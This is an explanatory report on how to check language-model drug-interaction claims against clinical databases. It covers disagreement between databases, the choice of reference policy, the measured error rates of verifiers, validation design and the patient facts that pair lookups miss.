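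Some of these disagreements are only about the severity label. Diclofenac with the anticoagulant rivaroxaban is rated major in Micromedex, moderate in Drugs.com and minor in Lexicomp, but all three recommend monitoring. Comparing advice instead of severity doesn't solve the problem in general, because agreement among the three databases was even lower for management (kappa 0.06) than for severity (0.16). Shareef and colleagues had to translate each publisher's wording into common categories, and acknowledge that this may have created some of the disagreement.

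Databases agree more on severity for other drugs. Fung and colleagues found more agreement than disagreement, especially for contraindicated pairs. *Comparison of potential drug-drug interactions with metabolic syndrome medications* reports that Micromedex and Drugs.com gave the same severity for only 37% of 1,285 pairs, but that total includes pairs that only one of them listed. Micromedex listed 724 pairs and Drugs.com listed 1,122, so both must have listed 561, and they gave the same severity for 481 (86%) of these. A hospital therefore can't assume that the disagreement over anticoagulants is typical of its other drugs.

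### Why the entries differ

Databases disagree partly because they cover different drugs. Only 690 ingredients appeared in all three sources Kontsioti and colleagues compared. When they counted only interactions between those ingredients, the share that appeared in only one source fell from 78% to 56%, and the share that appeared in all three rose from 6% to 16%. The remaining disagreement reflects which interactions editors include and how they record them.

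Database editors set different standards of evidence. The BNF includes "theoretical" interactions, which its editors predict from laboratory work or from the behaviour of similar drugs, and "anecdotal" ones, which may rest on a single case report. A publisher that required a study in humans would leave out both kinds.

The databases also define severity differently. In the BNF, a severe interaction may threaten life or do permanent harm. Micromedex's "major" category also includes interactions that may need medical intervention to prevent a serious adverse effect, which is a much lower threshold. That probably explains some of its high ratings. In the antidepressant study, 92 to 98% of the interactions listed in Micromedex were rated severe, while the other four checkers rated most of theirs moderate. The interaction between clarithromycin and the antidepressant fluvoxamine was rated severe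 in Micromedex, Epocrates and Medscape, moderate in Lexicomp and minor in Drugs.com.

The French Thesaurus has entries for whole drug classes, such as beta blockers, which Kontsioti and colleagues had to expand into individual drugs. One editorial decision about a class can therefore add dozens of pairs to one database and none to another. When a class entry had several severity ratings, the researchers kept the highest, which may overstate the risk for some drugs in the class.

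Legal caution may push publishers the same way, because patients are much more likely to sue over a missing warning than an unnecessary one. This explanation is plausible, but none of these comparisons tested it.

Finally, publishers update their databases on different schedules. Xu and colleagues note that their five checkers update weekly, monthly or quarterly, while the French agency revises its Thesaurus once a year. A newly published interaction can therefore appear in one database months before it appears in another.

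### "Not found" does not mean false

A database may lack an entry for a drug pair only because its editors never examined the pair, and a study from Vanderbilt University Medical Center shows that such pairs can be dangerous. In *Discovering Severe Adverse Reactions From Pharmacokinetic Drug-Drug Interactions*, Jeong, Su and colleagues (2024) used language-processing software to search the medical literature for severe reactions to drug combinations. According to the medical center, the search covered 160,321 articles and produced 111 candidate interactions. The team then looked for the same reactions in the records of more than 3.4 million patients.

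The records confirmed nine severe interactions that journals had already reported but DrugBank had never listed. One is methadone with the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, which may dangerously slow breathing. Another is the cancer drug ibrutinib with amiodarone, which may increase the risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

The evidence is observational, and it is weaker for some pairs than for others. Doctors prescribe amiodarone to people who already have rhythm problems, so existing heart disease may explain some of the extra atrial fibrillation. The team also compared its findings only with DrugBank, and commercial databases may list some of the nine pairs.

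Missing entries like those in the study can still distort a count of hallucinations. A language model may have learned about the interaction between methadone and ciprofloxacin from the same journal articles. If it warns of the interaction, a checker whose database lacks the pair returns "not found", and an evaluator who counts that as a hallucination penalises a correct answer. The checker would also miss a false assurance that the pair is safe, because the database has no entry to contradict it. Some of ChatGPT-5's 349 unlisted alerts in the intensive care study may also be correct.

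Some databases record that two drugs are safe together, which is much stronger evidence of safety than a missing entry. *Prevalence and Severity of Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients with Multiple Sclerosis* reports that MediQ, a Swiss checker, has separate categories for "no danger of interaction" and "lack of evidence", and that the British Stockley's Interaction Checker has a "no interaction" rating. By contrast, *Unveiling Drug-Drug Interactions in Dental Patients* reports that DrugBank's checker returns "No interactions found" with a caution that this doesn't establish that none exist.

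A checker should keep these results apart:

| Result of the lookup | If the model warned of an interaction | If the model called the pair safe |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit "no interaction" entry | Contradicted | Supported |
| Entry that reports a lack of evidence | Not found | Not found |
| No entry, though the database covers both drugs | Not found | Not found |
| The database does not cover one of the drugs | Unresolved | Unresolved |

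Phan and colleagues put four databases on one scale by grouping Lexicomp's A rating ("no known interaction"), Medscape's "no interactions found" and Micromedex's "unknown" as "none". That may be acceptable for counting interactions, but a checker that did the same would treat a missing entry as proof that a drug combination is safe.

The last row of the table matters most for herbal medicines. Of the 320 herb users in the Vietnamese study, 135 took at least one plant that none of the four databases covered. The most common was the leaf of *Syzygium nervosum*, locally called vối. A checker has no data to judge whether such a plant interacts with a drug, so reporting "no interactions found" would mislead the patient.

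A database can also list too many interactions. DrugBank held 12,128 interactions in 2014 and now holds more than 1.3 million. *The curse and blessing of abundance* (Udrescu, Ardelean and Udrescu, 2023) reports that the January 2022 version listed 1,236 approved drugs as interacting with ibuprofen. A model that warned about ibuprofen and a randomly chosen drug would have a good chance of matching an entry. A "supported" verdict based on such a database therefore means little unless the severity and the advice also match.

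### Five policies for choosing a reference

The simplest policy is to use one database as the reference, and anyone can repeat the lookup. If the same database also drives the hospital's prescribing alerts, clinicians won't see conflicting grades for the same drug pair. The drawback is that the checker inherits every gap in the database.

With **a union of several databases**, the checker accepts an interaction if any database lists it and uses the most serious grade given. The metabolic syndrome study similarly advises pharmacists to consult at least two databases. A union misses the fewest interactions but produces the most alerts. For Fung and colleagues' prescriptions, a union of the three databases would have produced between 145 alerts per 1,000 prescriptions, if Micromedex's alerts included all the others, and 254, if none overlapped.

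Under a **majority vote**, an interaction is accepted only if at least two of the three databases list it, so a missing entry counts against the interaction. In Kontsioti and colleagues' comparison, this rule would discard 78% of the listed pairs, including any that two of the publishers had never examined.

The votes may not be independent either. *Potential drug-drug interactions of antiretrovirals and antimicrobials detected by three databases* notes that Drugs.com gets its information from four suppliers, including Multum, Micromedex and Lexicomp. A vote that includes Drugs.com and one of its suppliers could count the same editors' judgment twice.

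No database reliably agrees with the majority, either. In *Evaluation of resources for analyzing drug interactions*, Patel and Beckett (2016) looked up 100 interactions, chosen with the help of practising pharmacists, in seven references. Coverage was good, at 67 to 97%. But Micromedex, the most consistent of the seven, matched the majority's content for only 70% of the interactions it listed, and Clinical Pharmacology did so for 35% of those it listed.

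The reference could be a short high-priority list, such as the US list of 360 drug pairs that Peters and colleagues used. The experts who chose those pairs considered how serious each interaction was, what made it more likely and whether the patient had alternatives. Almost every flag from such a list deserves attention. But none of the US list's 12 groups contains warfarin, so a checker that used only this list would miss the interaction between naproxen and warfarin. It would also return "not found" for most correct warnings.

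The reference could be a specialist source. HIV clinics can use the Liverpool HIV interactions database, which grades the severity of an interaction and the quality of the evidence. A cancer centre could give precedence to an oncology reference for drugs such as dasatinib and imatinib, for which class-wide advice can be wrong. Specialist sources don't always list more interactions. In the Vietnamese study, *Stockley's Herbal Medicines Interactions* listed 12 of the pairs, while Medscape, a general checker, listed 51. It is unclear whether the book's editors were stricter or had covered fewer plants.

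#### How the policy changes the error rate

The table below compares a hypothetical model's severity grades for eight drug pairs with the database grades that Shareef and colleagues recorded. The last two columns give the checker's verdict when it uses Lexicomp alone and when it uses a union policy, which takes the most serious of the three database grades.

| Drug pair | Model | Micromedex | Lexicomp | Drugs.com | Verdict: Lexicomp only | Verdict: union |
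|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amiodarone + clopidogrel | Major | Major | Minor | Moderate | Contradicted | Supported |
| Atorvastatin + dabigatran | Major | Major | Minor | Minor | Contradicted | Supported |
| Amiodarone + apixaban | Major | Major | Moderate | Moderate | Contradicted | Supported |
| Apixaban + celecoxib | Major | Major | Moderate | Major | Contradicted | Supported |
| Carbamazepine + rivaroxaban | Major | Major | Major | Major | Supported | Supported |
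| Spironolactone + valsartan | Major | Moderate | Major | Major | Supported | Supported |
| Atorvastatin + clopidogrel | Minor | Moderate | Minor | Moderate | Supported | Contradicted |
| Levothyroxine + pantoprazole | Minor | Moderate | Minor | Moderate | Supported | Contradicted |

The model's apparent error rate is 50% with Lexicomp and 25% with the union, though its answers are the same. The two policies flag no claims in common. The model seems to exaggerate risks when Lexicomp is the reference and to understate them when the union is. A majority vote would contradict four of the claims and would be tied for amiodarone with clopidogrel, which has a different grade in each database.

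A developer could therefore halve a product's reported error rate by switching the reference database, without changing the model. Anyone who publishes such a rate should name the database, report the "contradicted" and "not found" counts separately, and ideally repeat the count with a second database.

#### A workable combination

For a hospital, the best main reference is probably the licensed database that already drives its prescribing alerts. A specialist source can take precedence for the drugs it covers. The medication-list check can use both the main database's "avoid" pairs and the high-priority list. Including the list covers occasional gaps in the main database and adds very few flags.

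A second general database is most useful as a tiebreaker, consulted only when the main one has no entry or contradicts the model. If the second database agreed with the model, the checker would record the claim as disputed and show both entries. In the example above, Micromedex would support all four of the claims that Lexicomp contradicts, so none of them would count as a plain hallucination. None of the studies here tested this arrangement, but with a permissive second database, the checker would record many exaggerated warnings as disputed instead of hallucinated.

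### Licences, open sources and versions

The choice also depends on what a developer may legally use. Micromedex and Lexicomp require subscriptions, and a licence for staff to look up drugs doesn't necessarily allow software to run thousands of automated queries or pass the entries to a language model. DrugBank offers free data to students and professors, but it has separate datasets for commercial research and a separate clinical service for software developers. A university prototype may therefore need a new licence before a hospital can use it.

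When the US National Library of Medicine closed its free drug-interaction service, small developers lost their easiest option, though the library's drug-name and drug-class services remain free. According to the library's *FAQs* page, the sources behind the old service may still be available, including CredibleMeds' list of drugs that can cause torsades de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm.

Among open sources, DDInter is the closest to a clinical database. *Drug–drug interaction prediction* describes it as covering 236,834 interactions among 1,833 drugs, with mechanisms, risk levels and advice on adjusting treatment. That is about one in seven possible pairs of those drugs.

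Official drug labels are another free option, and they carry the regulator's authority. But they are written as prose, they often name drug classes instead of individual drugs, and the checker has to search both drugs' labels because the warning may appear in only one.

Free sources need testing before anyone relies on them. When Peters and colleagues checked two public sources against the 360 high-priority pairs in 2014, DrugBank contained 59% and the Veterans Affairs list, NDF-RT, contained 58%. Both sources lacked the same 88 pairs. Multum, which they accessed through Drugs.com, contained 91%. DrugBank has since grown about a hundredfold, so its old score is a poor guide to the current version's coverage, but any developer can easily repeat the test.

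A database can also change its rating of a drug pair over time. Bačar Bole, Nagode and colleagues (2023), in *Potential Drug-Drug Interactions among Patients with Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders*, ran the drug lists of the same 311 psychiatric inpatients through Lexicomp in 2014 and again in 2021. Of the 78 pairs that Lexicomp rated X (avoid) in 2014, only 38 still had that rating in 2021, and 16 other pairs had gained it. The combination of the antipsychotics haloperidol and quetiapine went from X to C (monitor therapy), so a model that recommends avoiding it would be correct only by the 2014 edition.

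Every verdict should include the name of the database, its version or release date, the date of the lookup and the grade returned. DrugBank keeps its old versions available for download, and Udrescu and colleagues retrieved every version from 2011 to 2022. DrugBank also publishes a *Known Issues* page, which is worth checking when verdicts shift unexpectedly after an update. Online checkers such as MediQ and Stockley's change continuously, so the safest record is a copy of the entry, if the licence allows one.

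## How accurate are the checker's own verdicts?

Even with a good database, a checker can misread a claim or compare it with the wrong entry. The most detailed count of such mistakes comes from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (November 2026), in which Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid audited every flag by hand. Their percentages may not hold for an interaction checker, because they tested claims about heart-disease guidelines, not drug interactions.

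### The cardiology study

The test used 160 questions about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines. A language model drafted the questions, and an internist reviewed and approved them all. GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then split each answer into single claims, compared each claim with five retrieved guideline passages, and labelled the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable.

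Masimov and colleagues compared four ways of retrieving passages: long passages, short passages, and short passages limited to either the relevant guideline or the relevant section. They ran each set-up three times on every question, for a total of 1,920 checked answers. The first round of checking flagged 606 claims as refuted. The researchers sorted all of these by hand, and the internist confirmed the ones classed as real hallucinations.

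| Result of the audit | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real hallucination: the claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| Verifier error: the claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 39% |
| Deviation from another source: the claim is correct by a different source, and the guideline doesn't contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| Version mismatch: the claim follows a different edition of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

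Precision ranged from 44.7% with long passages to 50.6% with passages from the relevant section, so using the number of flags as a count of hallucinations would have roughly doubled the true number. Many of the 606 flags are repeats because the four set-ups checked the same answers. When each claim is counted once, 59 of the 160 flagged claims (37%) were real hallucinations.

Most of the 59 were near misses. In 25, the model had changed a number, such as a dose or a cut-off, and in 14 it had made a recommendation too strong or too weak, or got its logic wrong. Only six had a citation to a part of the guideline that doesn't contain the claim. An interaction checker would face a similar problem when the model names the right drug pair but grades the severity one step too high.

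#### Errors the checks missed

Recall is harder to measure because nobody had a complete list of the errors, so Masimov and colleagues measured it against the 59 hallucinations that at least one check had flagged. A single run caught 35.6% to 41.2% of them, and three runs combined caught 71% to 80%. Of the hallucinations that a set-up caught at least once, it flagged only about 12% in all three runs.

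These figures probably reflect variation in the model's answers as well as in the checker's verdicts. Each run appears to have started with a newly written answer, so a hallucination that wasn't flagged in one run may not have been in that run's answer. Checking the same answer three times could therefore help less than the pooled figures suggest.

To estimate how many errors every check had missed, the internist judged 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts. They came from 300 accepted claims that a second model had already re-examined. The internist reviewed all 11 that the second model disputed, of which three were wrong, and 89 of the other 289, of which two were wrong. Weighting the two groups by their size gives the miss rate:

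(289/300 × 2/89) + (11/300 × 3/11) = 3.2%

The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the sample, runs from 0.7% to 6.7%.

The verifier accepted 14,274 claims, of which about 452 (3.2%) were probably wrong, more than the 284 errors it caught. A rough calculation from these counts gives an overall recall of 39% and a specificity of 98%. The interval for the number of missed errors is 95 to 963, so recall could be between 23% and 75%.

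#### A second verifier

The second model was GPT-5.4, which had also written the answers. It judged all 606 flagged claims and the 300 accepted ones using the same passages. The two models agreed on 74.2% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.505, indicating moderate agreement.

GPT-5.4 agreed with GPT-4.1-mini's flags on 234 of the 284 real hallucinations, but also on 113 of the 235 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had wrongly flagged. If a flag had required both models to refute the claim, precision would have risen from 47% to 61%, but 50 real hallucinations would have been missed. GPT-5.4 was more useful for finding errors that GPT-4.1-mini had missed. Among the claims GPT-4.1-mini accepted, those that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong about 12 times as often as the rest.

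Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 between the two language models that graded their drug-information test, but they decided against having pharmacists re-label the answer key. Even higher agreement wouldn't prove that either model is right, because both could make the same error about a drug.

### Harm from automatic correction

In the cardiology system, GPT-5.4 also rewrote the refuted claims and GPT-4.1-mini checked the new answer, for up to three rounds. Depending on the set-up, GPT-4.1-mini found no refuted claims left in 85.2% to 95.1% of cases, but this doesn't show that the final answers were correct.

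Correction did more good than harm among the audited claims. It cleanly repaired 38 of the 59 hallucinations and made another eight more defensible by toning them down. But it also introduced errors into 15 of the 75 correct claims that the verifier had wrongly flagged. The final answers still contained 76 claims that the verifier refuted, of which 27 were correct and 49 were errors. Correction had introduced 17 of those 49 errors (35%).

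Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but that figure covers just the errors the verifier was still flagging at the end. It excludes the estimated 452 wrong claims that the verifier had accepted, about one for every four answers.

The same thing could easily happen with interaction advice. A checker that drops the condition from "Clarithromycin is fine if you stop simvastatin until you finish it" will flag good advice as false reassurance. A model told to fix the supposed error may then tell a patient with a chest infection to avoid clarithromycin, and the patient may go without the antibiotic. Showing the original sentence beside the database entry is safer, because a pharmacist can see at once that the flag is wrong.

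### Which of these errors would a pair lookup share?

An interaction checker that looks up drug pairs by code has an easier task than a model that reads guideline passages, so it should avoid some, but not all, of the cardiology verifier's mistakes.

| Problem in the cardiology study | Would a pair lookup avoid it? |
|---|---|
| The search returns the wrong passage | Mostly. A search by drug code returns the entry for that pair or nothing, provided the names match |
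| Verdicts change from run to run | Yes for the lookup. No for claim extraction, if a language model does it |
| The verifier misjudges whether a claim contradicts the source | Partly. Software can compare coded severity grades exactly, but not doses, conditions or free-text advice |
| The claim is correct by another source | No. Interaction databases disagree so often that this may be more common |
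| The claim follows another edition | No, though a version date on each verdict makes the cause easier to find |
| Correction spoils a correct claim | Only if no software rewrites the answer |

The biggest gain should come in the 39% of flags that were verifier errors, because many of them resulted from small differences in wording between a claim and a passage. No one has yet measured how many would remain. Misread claims would probably become the largest group.

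The comparison is also incomplete because the cardiology system checked only what the answer said, so its 3.2% miss rate doesn't include advice that the answer left out. An interaction checker with a medication list can look for such omissions, but the study doesn't estimate how accurately it would find them.

### Other checkers with published error rates

Three other evaluations measure how well a medical checker finds errors. Zeba and colleagues ran a rule-based checker on hospital summaries. *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues, 2025) describes CHECK, which combines a database with a statistical classifier. *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) compares the sentences of discharge summaries with the patients' records.

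| Checker | Material | Recall for errors | Precision of flags | Main source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeba and colleagues | Statements in hospital summaries | 69% | 57% | Two clinicians |
| CHECK's classifier | Answers about clinical trials | 66% | 79% | A language model |
| CuraView | Contradictions in discharge summaries | 90.9% | 76.5% | The model that planted the errors |

Zeba and colleagues report a precision of 0.89 for their checker's "supported" verdicts. The figures here look worse because they cover its "not supported" verdicts, which matter more for catching hallucinations. Based on the published counts, the checker gave that verdict 1,158 times and was right 656 times, a precision of about 0.57. Its fixed rules make the verdicts repeatable but don't ensure that they are accurate.

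Some errors also arose before any rule ran. On a hand-labelled subset, the splitting step found 92.9% of the statements the reviewers identified, so about 7% were never checked. The labels are puzzling because the clinicians judged 97 of the 104 summaries consistent with the records, yet the counts imply about nine unsupported statements per summary.

#### CHECK

CHECK's database stage uses a language model to judge whether the database supports a statement and, separately, whether it contradicts the statement. If the model finds neither, the verdict is "coverage gap", which corresponds to "not found" in an interaction checker. The classifier works without the database. It measures how confident several language models are in each word of the answer and how much the models differ.

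The classifier's main result is an AUC of 0.95, meaning it has a 95% chance of scoring a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound answer. It therefore ranks answers well, but a working checker also needs a cut-off for flagging them, and at the reported cut-off the classifier missed a third of the hallucinations. When Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues scored single claims instead of whole answers, the AUC was 0.90 on clinical trials and 0.76 on a set of disease descriptions.

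The paper's numerical result for human review of the classifier covers only 20 coverage-gap answers, and the reviewers agreed with the classifier on 19 of them. The sample consisted of the ten answers with the highest hallucination scores and the ten with the lowest, so it left out the doubtful cases in the middle.

The paper also reports that CHECK cut a model's hallucination rate from 31% to 0.3%. The model had only the title of each trial when its rate was 31%, and a curated summary of the trial when its rate was 0.3%. Another copy of the same model judged the answers against those summaries. The 0.3% therefore mostly measures whether a model can repeat a text it was just given. A test of interaction advice would have the same flaw if the model was given Lexidrug entries and the checker then scored its answer against Lexidrug.

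#### CuraView

Ye and colleagues used one model to insert errors into real discharge summaries and another to find them. Reviewers who checked a sample by hand agreed with about 97% of the automatic labels. The test covered 1,103 sentences from 50 patients.

The recall of 90.9% applies to sentences that contradict the record. Results for particular types of error were much weaker, with F1 scores of 0.594 for medication errors and 0.111 for invented facts.

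Ye and colleagues then ran the system on 25 summaries written by Meditron-7B, an open medical model. The system raised 45 flags, 38 (84%) of them for invented facts. No clinician reviewed the flags, so nobody knows how many were correct. If they are roughly right, most of Meditron-7B's own errors were of the type the system was worst at identifying in the main test.

CuraView also holds no knowledge of drug interactions. If a patient's record listed clarithromycin and simvastatin together, a summary that repeated both would pass.

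CHECK's results also suggest that planted errors are easier to find. Its classifier caught 97% of the hallucinations that GPT-4o wrote on purpose, but 66% of those that arose when a model answered questions about trials. The two sets cover different subjects, which may explain part of the gap.

#### Tests on interaction claims

A search in December 2026 found no study that compared a checker's verdicts on a model's interaction claims with pharmacists' labels. Zhu and colleagues included interactions in their test of prescription checking, but too few to measure accuracy reliably.

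Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) ran the closest test of single claims in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*. They wrote ten true and ten false statements, most of them about medicines, on topics that included interactions. GPT-4o agreed with three pharmacists on all 20, and OpenBioLLM-70B, an open medical model, agreed on 19.

A perfect score on only ten false statements is compatible with a true recall as low as 72%. The statements were also short and self-contained, such as "Sumatriptan is used to treat dizziness and drowsiness", so the models did not have to resolve pronouns or interpret conditions.

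GPT-4o did less well on a full answer. Ryan and colleagues asked it to check a reply to a woman who might be pregnant and was taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can harm an unborn child. The reply told her in one passage to stop the drug after a positive pregnancy test and in another to stop at once. The pharmacists thought she should stop at once. GPT-4o rated every claim it identified as true, and it missed the contradiction even when a separate prompt asked it to look for contradictions.

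### Why rare errors lower precision

Most of these tests contained far more errors than ordinary use would. About a quarter of the statements in the test by Zeba and colleagues were unsupported, and CuraView rewrites 40% of suitable sentences by default. Precision would therefore be lower in ordinary use, as the first section's example showed.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 interaction claims and 3% are hallucinated. The checker has 90% recall and 95% specificity.

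- Of the 300 hallucinated claims, it flags 270 and misses 30.
- Of the 9,700 sound claims, it wrongly flags 5%, or 485.
- It therefore raises 755 flags, of which 270 (36%) are correct.

In general, if p is the share of claims that are wrong, precision = (recall × p) ÷ [recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]. The same checker gives very different results as p changes:

| Hallucinated claims | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Missed |
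|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,700 | 350 | 89% | 300 |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 100 |
| 3% | 270 | 485 | 36% | 30 |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| 0.2% | 18 | 499 | 3% | 2 |

When the hallucination rate falls from 10% to 1%, the checker misses 10 hallucinated claims instead of 100, but 85% of its flags are now false alarms.

At a 3% error rate, raising recall to 99% would lift precision only from 36% to 38%, while raising specificity to 99% would cut the false flags from 485 to 97 and lift precision to 74%. This favours exact lookups and narrow rules over a sensitive model judge, at least for flags that someone has to read.

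The chance of a false flag also rises with the number of claims in an answer. If an answer contains ten correct claims and the checker has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This assumes the mistakes are independent, but in a lookup many of them won't be, because software that misreads a phrase once will probably misread it every time. These repeated mistakes are annoying but relatively easy to fix, since a single new rule can remove hundreds of false flags.

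### A sound validation

No published figure applies directly, so a hospital or developer has to test the checker on interaction claims. The test needs both planted and naturally occurring errors, because each makes up for a weakness of the other.

**Planted errors** give the test enough examples of rare and dangerous errors. Pharmacists can start from answers they have approved and insert one error at a time, covering every type the checker is meant to catch, such as an invented interaction, a false reassurance, a wrong drug or a wrong severity. The wording should include brand names, misspellings, negations and conditions. The test should also include the unaltered answers, because any flags on them are false alarms.

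The number of examples of each error type matters more than the total. Catching nine of ten false reassurances gives a recall of 90%, with a confidence interval from 60% to 98%. The interval narrows to 74% to 97% for 27 of 30, and to 83% to 94% for 90 of 100. About 100 examples of each serious error type is therefore a reasonable target.

**Naturally occurring errors** show how the checker performs on the mistakes the model actually makes. They should come from the model in use, with real medication lists and ordinary questions, including questions that don't mention interactions. The results should be reported separately, because pooling them with results on planted errors would hide the kind of gap that appeared in CHECK.

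#### Reviewing accepted claims

Reviewing only the flagged claims measures the checker's precision but not its recall. In the 10,000-claim example, the checker accepts 9,245 claims, 30 of which are wrong. A pharmacist who reviewed 300 accepted claims at random would expect to find about one error and could easily find none. Even then, up to about 1% of the accepted claims, or 92, could be wrong, and recall could be as low as 75%.

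A larger random sample narrows that range. An option that takes less work is to review more of the claims where errors are likely, such as those that a second model disputes, and then weight the results as Masimov and colleagues did. The sample must still include some randomly chosen claims, because otherwise reviewers would miss errors that both models accept.

The medication-list check needs its own sample because it is meant to detect missing warnings rather than wrong sentences. Reviewers should read each complete answer alongside the patient's drug list and note every important interaction the answer leaves out.

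#### Blind review

Pharmacists should judge flagged and accepted claims in random order, without seeing the checker's verdicts, because reviewers may agree too readily with reported errors. *One note in three* (2026) audited AI scribes, which write clinical notes from consultations. One clinician upheld 20 of 21 reported errors, a precision of 95% (interval 77% to 99%), and another upheld 12 of 12. But the reviewers also endorsed all 13 decoys, which a panel of language models had considered and rejected as errors. Either the panel was wrong every time or the reviewers tended to agree with whatever was presented as an error, and nobody would have noticed either problem without the decoys.

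One reviewer is not enough, even a senior one. The cardiology study relied on a single internist, and the pharmacist who worked from memory in the test by Zhu and colleagues missed more than half of the problems. *Extracting Clinical Guideline Information Using Two Large Language Models*, a study of how genes affect drug treatment, used a better method. Five pharmacists from hospitals of different sizes labelled each recommendation independently, then met to settle their differences. The study also ran each of 385 drug-gene pairs 20 times through two language models and sent inconsistent results for manual review. A checker that uses a language model for extraction needs similar repeat runs on identical answers.

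#### An independent reference

The pharmacists should also use sources other than the checker's own database. If DrugBank lacks a pair such as methadone with ciprofloxacin and the pharmacists check only DrugBank, they will accept a false reassurance about that pair and the test will record no error. A second database helps, but for disputed pairs the pharmacists need drug labels and the original studies.

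In *Confident but unsupported*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested five models on drugs that may injure the liver. They gave the models only research evidence from PubMed and reserved the curated liver-injury databases for scoring the answers.

#### What to report

The report should give precision and recall for each severity category and each type of error, because an overall accuracy figure would hide the most important results. A checker that catches 95% of all errors is still a poor safeguard if it catches only 60% of the claims that wrongly call a contraindicated pair safe. Every figure needs a confidence interval, calculated by grouping claims from the same answer. The 606 cardiology flags came from only 160 distinct claims, so they contain much less information than 606 independent results would.

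The report should count unresolved claims separately. Otherwise, a developer could raise precision by having the checker leave every difficult claim unresolved. The report should also state how common errors were in the test, so that a hospital can use the formula above to recalculate precision for its own error rate.

The results apply only to the combination of model, extraction prompt and database version that was tested. If any of these changes, the developer can rerun the planted-error test automatically, but pharmacists will have to read a new sample of natural answers.

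## What does a working check still miss?

The checker will still pass some dangerous answers even if it reads every claim correctly, matches every drug name and finds a sound database entry for every pair that interacts. This is because the lookup uses only the two drugs and no information about the patient.

### Facts about the patient

Personal facts can make a listed pair acceptable, and they can make a prescription dangerous when no pair is listed at all.

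| Fact | Example | What a pair lookup returns |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | Ibuprofen for someone whose kidneys are failing | Nothing, because there is no second drug |
| Age | Amitriptyline, which can cause confusion, for a 76-year-old with memory problems | Nothing |
| Allergy | A cephalosporin antibiotic for someone allergic to penicillin | Nothing |
| Genetics | Simvastatin for someone whose genes produce a weak form of OATP1B1 | Nothing |
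| Dose | Simvastatin 10 mg with diltiazem, which is within FDA's limit | The same warning as for 40 mg |
| Route | Fluoroquinolone eye drops with a drug that disturbs heart rhythm | The same warning as for the tablets |
| Timing | An antacid four hours after rilpivirine | The same warning as for taking them together |

A language model could in principle weigh all of this, and *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do. It contains 5,001 invented prescriptions for 87 common outpatient drugs, each with a 20-field patient profile. The model has to decide whether the prescription is safe for that patient and name which of 17 kinds of risk apply. Claude wrote the scenarios from Drugs.com and DrugBank documents, and five medical students reviewed about a tenth of them. Roughly half of the safe cases look risky. For example, the patient may have kidney impairment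 that is too mild to matter at the proposed dose.

Of the 2,659 unsafe scenarios, 1,226 involve a drug-drug interaction. Even a perfect interaction check would miss the other 1,433 (54%). The researchers tried to match the mix of risks to ordinary practice, but they chose it themselves, so this share is only a rough guide.

#### With and without the profile

Khosravi and colleagues held out 729 scenarios covering 11 drugs for testing. They ran four untrained open models on these scenarios twice, once with the patient profile and once with the profile left blank. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points for every model, and two of the four did slightly better without the profile.

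The test's design may explain part of this. Each scenario also includes a short question, such as one about a 72-year-old man taking warfarin and aspirin, and the question apparently stayed in the prompt when the profile was blank. When the researchers removed every mention of the patient, accuracy fell from about 79% to 68–69% for two of the models. The models could evidently use a fact stated in the question, but they gained almost nothing from 20 fields they had to search.

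Training on the profiles helped but also caused more false alarms, as the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, show. Each of the last three versions starts from the second.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Unsafe prescriptions caught | Safe prescriptions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| Trained on worked explanations | 98.4% | 24.6% |
| Also trained to write out a field-by-field check | 97.1% | 17.1% |
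| Also trained with rewards for naming the right risks | 95.5% | 12.9% |
| Also trained on preferences between answers | 88.1% | 10.6% |

The field-by-field check reduced false alarms only when the model wrote the check itself. When the researchers put a ready-made check in the prompt, the false-alarm rate stayed at 24.9%. The reward training was less dependable, and in another small model, ShieldGemma-2B, it raised the false-alarm rate from 15.4% to 40.1%.

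The most accurate model, Qwen3-14B with the field-by-field check, caught 96.0% of unsafe prescriptions and wrongly flagged 7.2% of safe ones. It was much better at naming interactions (an F1 of 84) than dosage problems (62) or allergies (51), which makes it less useful to a hospital that already has an interaction lookup and needs help with dosages and allergies.

The same model was close to useless as a filter on real patients. Khosravi and colleagues took records from a US side-effect database, a national health survey and a hospital, and used fixed rules to label each prescription safe or unsafe. Qwen3-14B with the field-by-field check flagged 91% to 98% of the patients whom the rules classed as safe, compared with 57% to 67% for the untrained version. They treat these rates as upper bounds because the rules can miss genuine hazards. They suggest that the models learned to equate detail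 with danger from invented profiles, which were simpler than the detailed records of real patients.

#### Rules that join a drug to a fact

For now, fixed rules look like the better way to add patient facts. *Impact of an Alert-Based Inpatient Clinical Decision Support Tool* describes a rule that doesn't require a second drug. If a patient's earlier heart tracing (ECG) shows a QTc of 500 milliseconds or more, an alert interrupts a prescriber who orders a drug that can disturb heart rhythm. QTc measures how long the heart's main chambers take to recover electrically after a beat, and a long interval can lead to a fatal rhythm.

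Such rules take few resources to run, but building up a set of them is slow. The hospital system introduced this one for haloperidol in 2011, for sotalol in 2015 and for most of the other drugs in 2016. The rule also needs an ECG on record, so a patient who has never had one gets no alert.

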